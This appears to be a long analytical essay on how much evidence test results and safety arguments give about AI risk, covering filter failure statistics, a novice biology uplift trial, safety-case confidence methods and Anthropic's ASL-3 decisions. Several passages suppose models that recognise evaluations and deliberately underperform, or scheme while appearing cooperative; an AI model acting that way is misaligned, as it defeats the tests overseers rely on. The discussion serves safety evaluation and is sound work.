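Suppose a tester sends 300 dangerous requests to a model, and its filter blocks them all. The filter may be perfect, or it may have rare failures that the 300 requests happened to miss. If the filter has a probability *p* of failing on each request, and the requests are independent, the probability that it blocks all 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this is 4.9%. A filter that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore block all 300 requests less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say the tester has shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

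To find the limit *p* for any number of trials *n*, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) credits to two papers from the early 1980s. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. After 100 uneventful operations, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above 3%.

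Under the rule, excluding a small risk takes a very large number of trials. Supporting a claim that a filter fails less than once in a million requests takes 3 million trials without a failure. The example safety case objective quoted earlier, a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 10 million, would require 30 million years of operation without a disaster. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failure, to get back to 1%.

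A computer can send 3 million requests to a filter in a few days, so the number of trials may not be the main difficulty for AI. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. If a filter fails once in a million attempts and an attacker automates a million attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

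95% confidence also does not mean a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit. Suppose a tester knows that 90% of filters of a certain design fail 1% of the time and the other 10% fail 0.1% of the time. If one of these filters passes 300 trials without failing, there is still a 37% chance that it is one of the worse ones, because most of the filters are.

### Software that must almost never fail

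Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

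If an engineer starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is and then runs it for *t* hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the engineer would first have to run the program for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

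Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and calculated an expected test time of about 1.14 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers. Even these figures are for the shortest possible test, which stops at the first failure and leaves a large chance of a wrong verdict.

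Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

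A good track record helps less than people might expect. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the engineer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will work next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the developer in an earlier example, whose last 20 models all proved harmless, this gives 21/22, so the next model has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous. With the losses used before, that chance is too low to justify a ban but about 40 times the level at which the developer should add the cheap safeguard. The formula also assumes that the next model is like the others.

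Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would raise confidence somewhat, but not by the factors of thousands or millions that such targets require. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* says the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognised how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability through statistical testing.

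The aviation guidelines set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini considered that far short of the assurance needed. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from something other than that software. The British approach seems better for AI because it doesn't depend on a failure rate that no test could support. But the additional protection has to fail for different reasons than the software does. Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 may well miss the same ones.

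### When does finding nothing count?

Those results concern failures that occur by chance during use. A dangerous capability is usually easier to find, because a model that can explain a laboratory method can probably do so whenever someone asks in the right way. A tester may need only one good question rather than 3 million ordinary ones, but it is hard to know whether anyone has asked the right one.

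Failing to find something is evidence that it is absent, unless the search had no chance of finding it. Someone who looks round a small flat and sees no piano can be sure there isn't one, but the same look would reveal almost nothing about whether a lost earring is there. When a test finds no sign of a capability, the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is how many times more probable a clean result is if the capability is absent than if it is present.

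Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Testers search for it and find nothing. If their method never gives false alarms, the result has the following effect:

| Chance that the search would find a real capability | Likelihood ratio in favour of absence | Chance that the capability is present after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 28% |
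| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 5 | 8% |
| 98% | 50 | 0.9% |

A report that testers "found no evidence" of a capability could describe any row of this table. Readers need the figure in the first column. Developers could estimate it by training copies of the model to have and hide a similar but harmless capability, then asking testers who don't know how it is hidden to look for it. If the testers found it in only one copy out of ten, their failure to find anything in the real model would be very weak evidence that the capability is absent.

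Repeating a weak search helps only if the new search could find what the old one missed. If three teams each have a 50% chance of finding a problem that exists, and their failures are independent, three clean results lower the reviewer's estimate that there is a problem from 30% to 5%. If all three use the same questions and methods, they may miss the same thing, and the estimate could stay near 18%, where it was after the first clean result.

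### Why a test can miss a real capability

The simplest reason is that testers don't bring out the model's full abilities, which researchers call *under-elicitation*. A model may fail when asked a plain question but succeed when given a search tool, more time or a better explanation of the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that outsiders may spend months after a release building tools and techniques that make a model more useful. A test on release day cannot include those later tools and techniques.

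A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have identified the evaluation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily hide a capability. But suppose a test would find a capability 90% of the time if the model performed at its full ability, and there is a 30% chance that the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. The chance of finding the capability falls to 63%, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result falls from 10 to 2.7.

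Tests can also overstate a danger by measuring something easier than the real task. METR notes that early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%, and their average score on a test of virology knowledge from 5% to 28%. These results don't show whether a beginner given a good answer could carry it out in a laboratory.

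### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of whether AI helps novices do hands-on biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer.

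From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence but used materials that pose little danger. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus).

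Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well relative to the internet group about 76% of the time by chance.

This surprised the forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Hong and colleagues had based the size of the trial on even higher rates, 19% and 40%.

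Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore find "no significant difference" 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5 in favour of no effect. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. If the trial had achieved the 90% chance of detection it was designed for, the ratio would have been 9.5 and the probability would have fallen below 10%.

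The result is better evidence against the large effects that many experts expected. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 against an effect that large. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the trial, and a modest change seems right.

Partial progress looked more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The cell-growing result narrowly missed the usual 5% level for significance. It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance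 of at least one significant result would still be up to 19%.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. But a decision-maker who ignored it would discard most of the trial's data.

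### One result under several standards

Hong and colleagues report an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task, but they don't report the probability that it makes success more than twice as likely. Fitting a log-normal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio) to their interval gives a rough estimate of 13%. The same curve gives an 85% chance of any benefit, very close to the published figure, so its shape is probably about right.

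Suppose that anything more than a doubling would make a model dangerous, and that the losses are the ones used in earlier sections. The same data then lead to the following decisions:

| Standard | What the data would have to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional significance, main measure | A difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time | Not met, at 76% |
| Balance of probabilities, any benefit | More than a 50% chance that AI helps | Met, at 85% |
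| Balance of probabilities, danger | More than a 50% chance of an effect above twofold | Not met, at 13% |
| Rule-in standard at 95% | At least 95% confidence that the effect is above twofold | Not met, so no safeguards |
| Rule-out standard at 95% | At least 95% confidence that the effect is below twofold | Not met, at 87%, so safeguards apply |
| Cost-based, release or ban only | More than a 9.1% chance of danger | Met, so ban |
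| Cost-based, with a cheap safeguard that removes 90% of the harm | Between 0.11% and 49.5% for release with the safeguard | Met, so release with the safeguard |

Headlines that AI "did not help" and that AI "probably helped" could both describe this trial accurately. The standards in the table give different results mostly because they test different claims and put the burden of proof on different sides. For a company deciding whether to keep its filters, the result falls in what Anthropic has called a "zone of ambiguity", and the significance test alone would be a poor reason to remove them.

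The result also depends heavily on the choice of twofold as the threshold. If only a threefold effect would be dangerous, the same approximation puts the chance of an effect that large at about 1%, which easily meets the rule-out standard. If a 1.5-fold effect would be enough, the chance is about 41%. Scientists can estimate how likely each effect size is, but they can't say which sizes are dangerous without some idea of how many people would try to cause harm and how often they would otherwise fail. The failure rate matters because doubling a 6.6% chance of success adds far more risk than doubling a chance of 1 in 10,000.

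The effect of AI on a whole project may also differ from its effect on a typical task. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, it would make success on all three 2.7 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated a smaller effect for the three core tasks together, 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The trial left out other steps that a real project would require, including finding the materials and setting up a laboratory. AI might help with those steps too, or almost every beginner might fail at them whatever advice they had.

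The participants may also have used AI less well than a determined attacker would. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the heaviest users of AI were no more successful at growing cells than the others, which is evidence against the idea that people just needed to use it more. METR says nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

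### What the trial cannot show about later models

The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models available in mid-2025. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because models and tools were improving and people were getting better at using them.

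A modest improvement could change the decision. If the central estimate for a newer model were 1.8 instead of about 1.4, with the same uncertainty, the chance of an effect above twofold would rise from 13% to about 37%. Researchers can't infer that central estimate from a written test, because the trial showed that high scores can go with small effects in the laboratory. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

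METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean, while companies keep running those tests on every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost. Finding skilled staff was harder than finding money, and four people spent more than a year on the project. METR also suggests that developers build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since a good filter can take months to develop.

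The proposal depends on a company being able to tighten safeguards after a release, and METR says it would not work where the company can't reverse its decision. A company that publishes its model's weights would therefore need the laboratory evidence before release.

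## How confident can anyone be in a safety argument?

Test results support a claim of safety only through an argument, and the argument can be wrong. A developer may calculate that a model has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a disaster, but that figure is reliable only if the developer has understood the danger and made no arithmetic errors. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much a hidden mistake can affect such an estimate.

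### When the argument may be flawed

Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. The probability of disaster is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only the first of these terms, P(*X* if *A*), and readers have to estimate the others. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion brings the total to just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. The total would be almost the same if the report had given one in a trillion.

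This limits what a safety case can establish. The objective quoted earlier is a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 10 million. If a flaw in the case would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of such a flaw must be below 1 in 10,000 to meet that objective.

Few arguments are extremely reliable. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but one statistical estimate suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

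"Probing the Improbable", a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, distinguishes three ways a safety argument can be flawed. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model of the particular case may be incomplete. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

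### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their reasoning on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and that the stars have survived. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

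Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%, over a million times the risk they had calculated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument had overlooked the Russian roulette problem described earlier, which makes the Earth's survival so far weak evidence of safety.

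People feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small is almost irrelevant, because the physics is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion lives at stake, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

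This last step seems the weakest. Someone who discovers a flaw in a safety argument goes back to whatever they believed before reading it, and they may have had good reasons to think the disaster far-fetched. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the gap they had found, their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. A flaw in an AI safety case is more worrying, because many experts considered a disaster plausible before they saw any developer's safety case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny".

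### Does this prove too much?

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any correction would raise it. The same small doubt would make little difference to an estimate of 10%.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could be enough. One answer is to add independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The Geneva safety analysis took this approach: black holes should evaporate; if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge; and if they could lose it, the survival of certain dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds. The benefit depends on independence, which is as hard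 to establish for arguments as it is for separately written programs.

Critics also asked whether the reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for the pencil because nobody can describe how either choice would cause a catastrophe. But an AI model could cause harm by helping someone make a weapon, so the risks of releasing it and withholding it need not be equal.

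The argument against taking the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value might itself be flawed. But even if there were a 90% chance that readers should accept that figure, the overall estimate would still be about one in 10 million, 100 times what the report gives.

### Searching for defeaters

Engineers who review safety arguments usually look for flaws before they try to quantify their confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers first check that the evidence is good and that the conclusion follows from it. They then search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might fail, and estimate probabilities last.

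A developer might claim that it could take a dangerous model offline within a day, and cite a successful drill. A reviewer could attack this in three ways:

- by contradicting the claim, for instance with a real emergency in which the shutdown took a week;
- by questioning the evidence, if the people who ran the drill also wrote the only record of it;
- by accepting both the drill and the record but denying that they support the claim, because managers may hesitate when a real shutdown would cost money.

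The developer must answer each defeater, change the system, or show that the remaining doubt poses negligible risk. The aim is to challenge the case so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that reviewers have considered and dealt with. This is a better guide than a developer's general sense of confidence, but a short list may only mean that nobody looked hard. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) therefore want outsiders to review the case with the explicit goal of finding faults. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

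### Can anyone calculate confidence?

Some engineers go further and calculate confidence with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims feeding into it. The network can account for several pieces of evidence sharing a cause. For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and each testing team is equally likely to be good or bad. If the ability is real, a good team finds it 90% of the time and a bad team 10% of the time. Neither kind of team reports an ability that isn't there. Two clean results from separate teams lower the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 9.7%. Two clean results from the same team lower it only to 14.9%, because if the team is bad, both tests are weak.

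The calculation is correct if the inputs are, but the inputs are usually somebody's judgement. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposed methods in a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, and most of the others used rival theories of evidence. For each method, they tried to construct a case in which it gave an implausible answer. They succeeded for nine, and had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

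Some methods could hide missing or unfavourable evidence. If a case covers 21 hazards, of which 20 are fully controlled and one is not controlled at all, averaging them gives 95% confidence in the system. Some results also depended on how the analyst divided up the hazards. Splitting one of the controlled hazards into ten raises the average to 97%, although the system is just as dangerous.

Graydon and Holloway's more serious complaint was that supporters had barely tested whether the methods work. Most offered a single example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, and another asked 21 safety experts for their opinion after a presentation. Neither shows that a high score goes with a safe system. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one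 positively.

### A cyber safety case and fifty artificial experts

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an AI safety case. They started from a published template for an inability argument, whose main claim is that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template divides this into two claims: that the model would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, and that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second claim relies on noticing new attacks quickly and withdrawing the model.

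They concentrated on one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer could do this within seven days. It has three steps, each with its own evidence and a supporting assumption, such as that a drill resembled a real emergency. They gave each an invented probability for illustration:

| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any new type of attack within one day | 60% | 80% |
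| Update the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% |

A seventh component, the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay, had a confidence of 80%. Multiplying all seven confidences gives 17%. A more cautious method from Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts instead (40% + 20% + 10% and so on). Here the doubts total 150%, which leaves no confidence.

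The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence in this fragment by either method. If the fragment had 50 components instead of seven, multiplication would require about 99.9% in each. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to achieve, and noted that 95% might be too low for a serious danger.

They also looked for a repeatable way to obtain the probabilities. In the *Delphi method*, experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the answers were close together. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers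 stayed stable.

They tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative, for instance by saying 30% every time when 30% of the events occur, and the panel's answers were less decisive than the humans'.

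The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was valid:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data would undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
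| Developers cannot see how others improve the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. That repeatability is useful to an auditor, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. The answers to seven very different questions also all fell between 62% and 73%, which is suspicious. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to keep using human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

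Some difficulties would remain even with better forecasters. Some of the probabilities concern how executives will behave in an emergency that has not happened. The claims also depend on one another, since the same team and budget may support all three steps. If reviewers split an argument into more steps to examine it more carefully, multiplying the probabilities gives a lower result, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of a case than for deciding whether it is good enough.

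In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use, because both give very low results and largely ignore the structure of the argument. Their replacement takes account of why a claim has several supports. If testing and a separate analysis of the code each independently have a 90% chance of catching a fault, a developer who uses both has a 99% chance of catching it. Multiplying 90% by 90% would give 81%, which is lower than the chance with either check alone.

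The low scores in the cyber example therefore come partly from the method. Bloomfield and Rushby say the new method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found. That is progress, but Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Avoiding known mistakes is less of an achievement than predicting which systems turn out to be safe.

### How much evidence would rule out scheming?

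The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made one of the few numerical estimates of how much evidence a safety case for very advanced AI would need. He considered the risk that systems better than top human experts at almost all intellectual work would be *scheming*, or covertly pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate. He thought there was about a 15% chance that all the available evidence would look very favourable. Even then, he could imagine his probability of scheming falling only to about 3%. A developer would still need further evidence that was 13 times as likely to appear if the model were safe as if it were not.

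The 13:1 ratio comes from Greenblatt's target of a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). A 3% probability is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. Dividing by 13 gives 0.0024, a probability of about 0.24%. The exact ratio for 0.25% is 12.3. This calculation assumes that every case of scheming leads to catastrophe unless something prevents it. If only half of scheming models would cause one, a ratio of about 6 would be enough. A looser target would also lower the ratio. Greenblatt had some sympathy for 1%, which would require a ratio of only about 3.

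The starting probability matters at least as much. If someone begins at 20%, the favourable evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 8 to bring them down to 3%. The same evidence would leave people with other starting points in very different positions:

| Probability of scheming at the start | After the favourable evidence | Further likelihood ratio needed for 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 49 |
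| 20% | 3% | 12 |
| 5% | 0.65% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.12% | None |

Two reviewers could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether the safety case had succeeded. Greenblatt expected this. He said his figures were meant to reflect the views of well-regarded safety researchers, some of whom might be two to four times as optimistic as he was.

A developer also can't expect new evidence to lower its risk estimate on average. If it puts the risk at 20% and sees a 15% chance that a result will lower its estimate to 3%, its estimates after the other possible results must average 23%. If that average were lower, the developer would already expect its estimate to fall and should lower it now.

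A ratio of 13 is demanding because a test with no false alarms would have to catch 92% of scheming models, even though they would be trying to pass it. Ord and colleagues' reasoning also applies here. If the further argument is worth 13:1 when sound but has a 10% chance of being worthless, the remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.24% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 0.5%, which is twice the target. To keep the risk within 0.25%, the chance that the argument is worthless would have to be below about 0.5%.

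### When experts disagree

Estimates of the overall risk from AI vary at least as widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5%, but the mean was 14.4% because some people gave very high answers. These forecasts predate the current models, and opinions may have changed since.

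A decision-maker who wants a single number can average the estimates in more than one way. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%. Averaging the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root, gives 1.1%. The difference is modest here but grows as the estimates move further apart. If one expert says one in a million and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5%, while averaging the odds gives 0.03%.

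The ordinary average is right for a decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. It gives the same result as the flawed-argument formula with a 50% chance that the optimist has made a mistake and a 10% chance of disaster if so. Averaging the odds lets one extremely confident optimist almost cancel a warning, which seems unwise when the optimist's argument may have a hidden flaw. But the ordinary average gives careless high answers a lot of influence, so someone should ask for the reasons behind them.

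Both kinds of average can also mislead when experts have different evidence. Two reviewers might each start at 50% and drop to 20% after reading a reassuring study. If they read the same study, the combined estimate should stay at 20%. But if they read two independent studies of equal strength, it should fall to about 6%, lower than either reviewer's figure.

Using the worst credible estimate avoids averaging, but it makes the result depend on how many experts are asked. If each expert has a 5% chance of giving a wildly exaggerated figure, a panel of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such figure. Consulting more experts should improve an estimate, but under this rule it can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

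Reporting the spread of experts' estimates preserves information that is lost in a single number. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement alongside any numerical confidence. It would also help to say whether the experts disagree about the evidence or about their starting assumptions, since another test could settle only a disagreement about the evidence.

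Sometimes the decision is the same across the whole range of estimates. Greenblatt suggested that the entire AI industry should ideally share a risk budget of about 0.25%. The tournament's superforecasters were far more optimistic than the AI experts, but even their median estimate, 0.38%, was above that limit.

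## How have AI developers judged dangerous capabilities when tests were inconclusive?

Developers release new models every few months, so they cannot wait for experts to agree about the risk. Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had to decide how to handle models that might have been close to a dangerous level of ability, after inconclusive tests. In most cases they added safeguards and said they were unsure. Anthropic has been less consistent at its higher thresholds, where the matching safeguards are expensive or do not yet exist.

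### "Sufficiently far" from the threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied on tests it chose in advance and a sixfold safety margin, or "scaling buffer," between the tested model and the threshold. A year later the company admitted that it could not measure the buffer with confidence and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with a requirement to argue that a model is below the threshold.

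Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this demand. A model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if the company showed that its abilities were "sufficiently far" below each capability threshold. To do so, the company had to:

- identify the most likely and most harmful ways in which people could misuse the model;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
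- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out;
- forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic could not show all this, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. This rule-out standard was strict because a model just below the threshold would fail it. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a long period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk, and said it would apply the safeguards anyway.

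The policy gave no number for the distance or the confidence required, so two people could apply it honestly to the same results and disagree. It called for "strong evidence" and a "compelling case", and left the chief executive and one other officer to decide whether the company had provided them.

### Stronger safeguards without a finding

The rule's first big test came in May 2025, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need stronger protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing that protection anyway because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold.

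Anthropic then released Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL-3 protections* said that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Classifiers (smaller AI systems that check questions and answers) would block a narrow class of information about weapons. They were meant to stop long chains of help with a weapon, not to hide single facts that anyone could look up. They moderately increased the computing needed and sometimes blocked harmless questions. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, would make it harder to steal the model's weights.

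The announcement was ambiguous about whether Anthropic had a choice. It described a rule-out standard, under which the policy required ASL-3 unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which it had not done for Opus 4. But it also called the step proactive and said that the policy allowed the company to err on the side of caution, which implies that Anthropic was being more careful than it had to be.

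Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Thirteen months later, it was still using ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models and found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the threshold. This is to be expected under a rule-out standard, because as models improve, each new one is harder to clear than the last.

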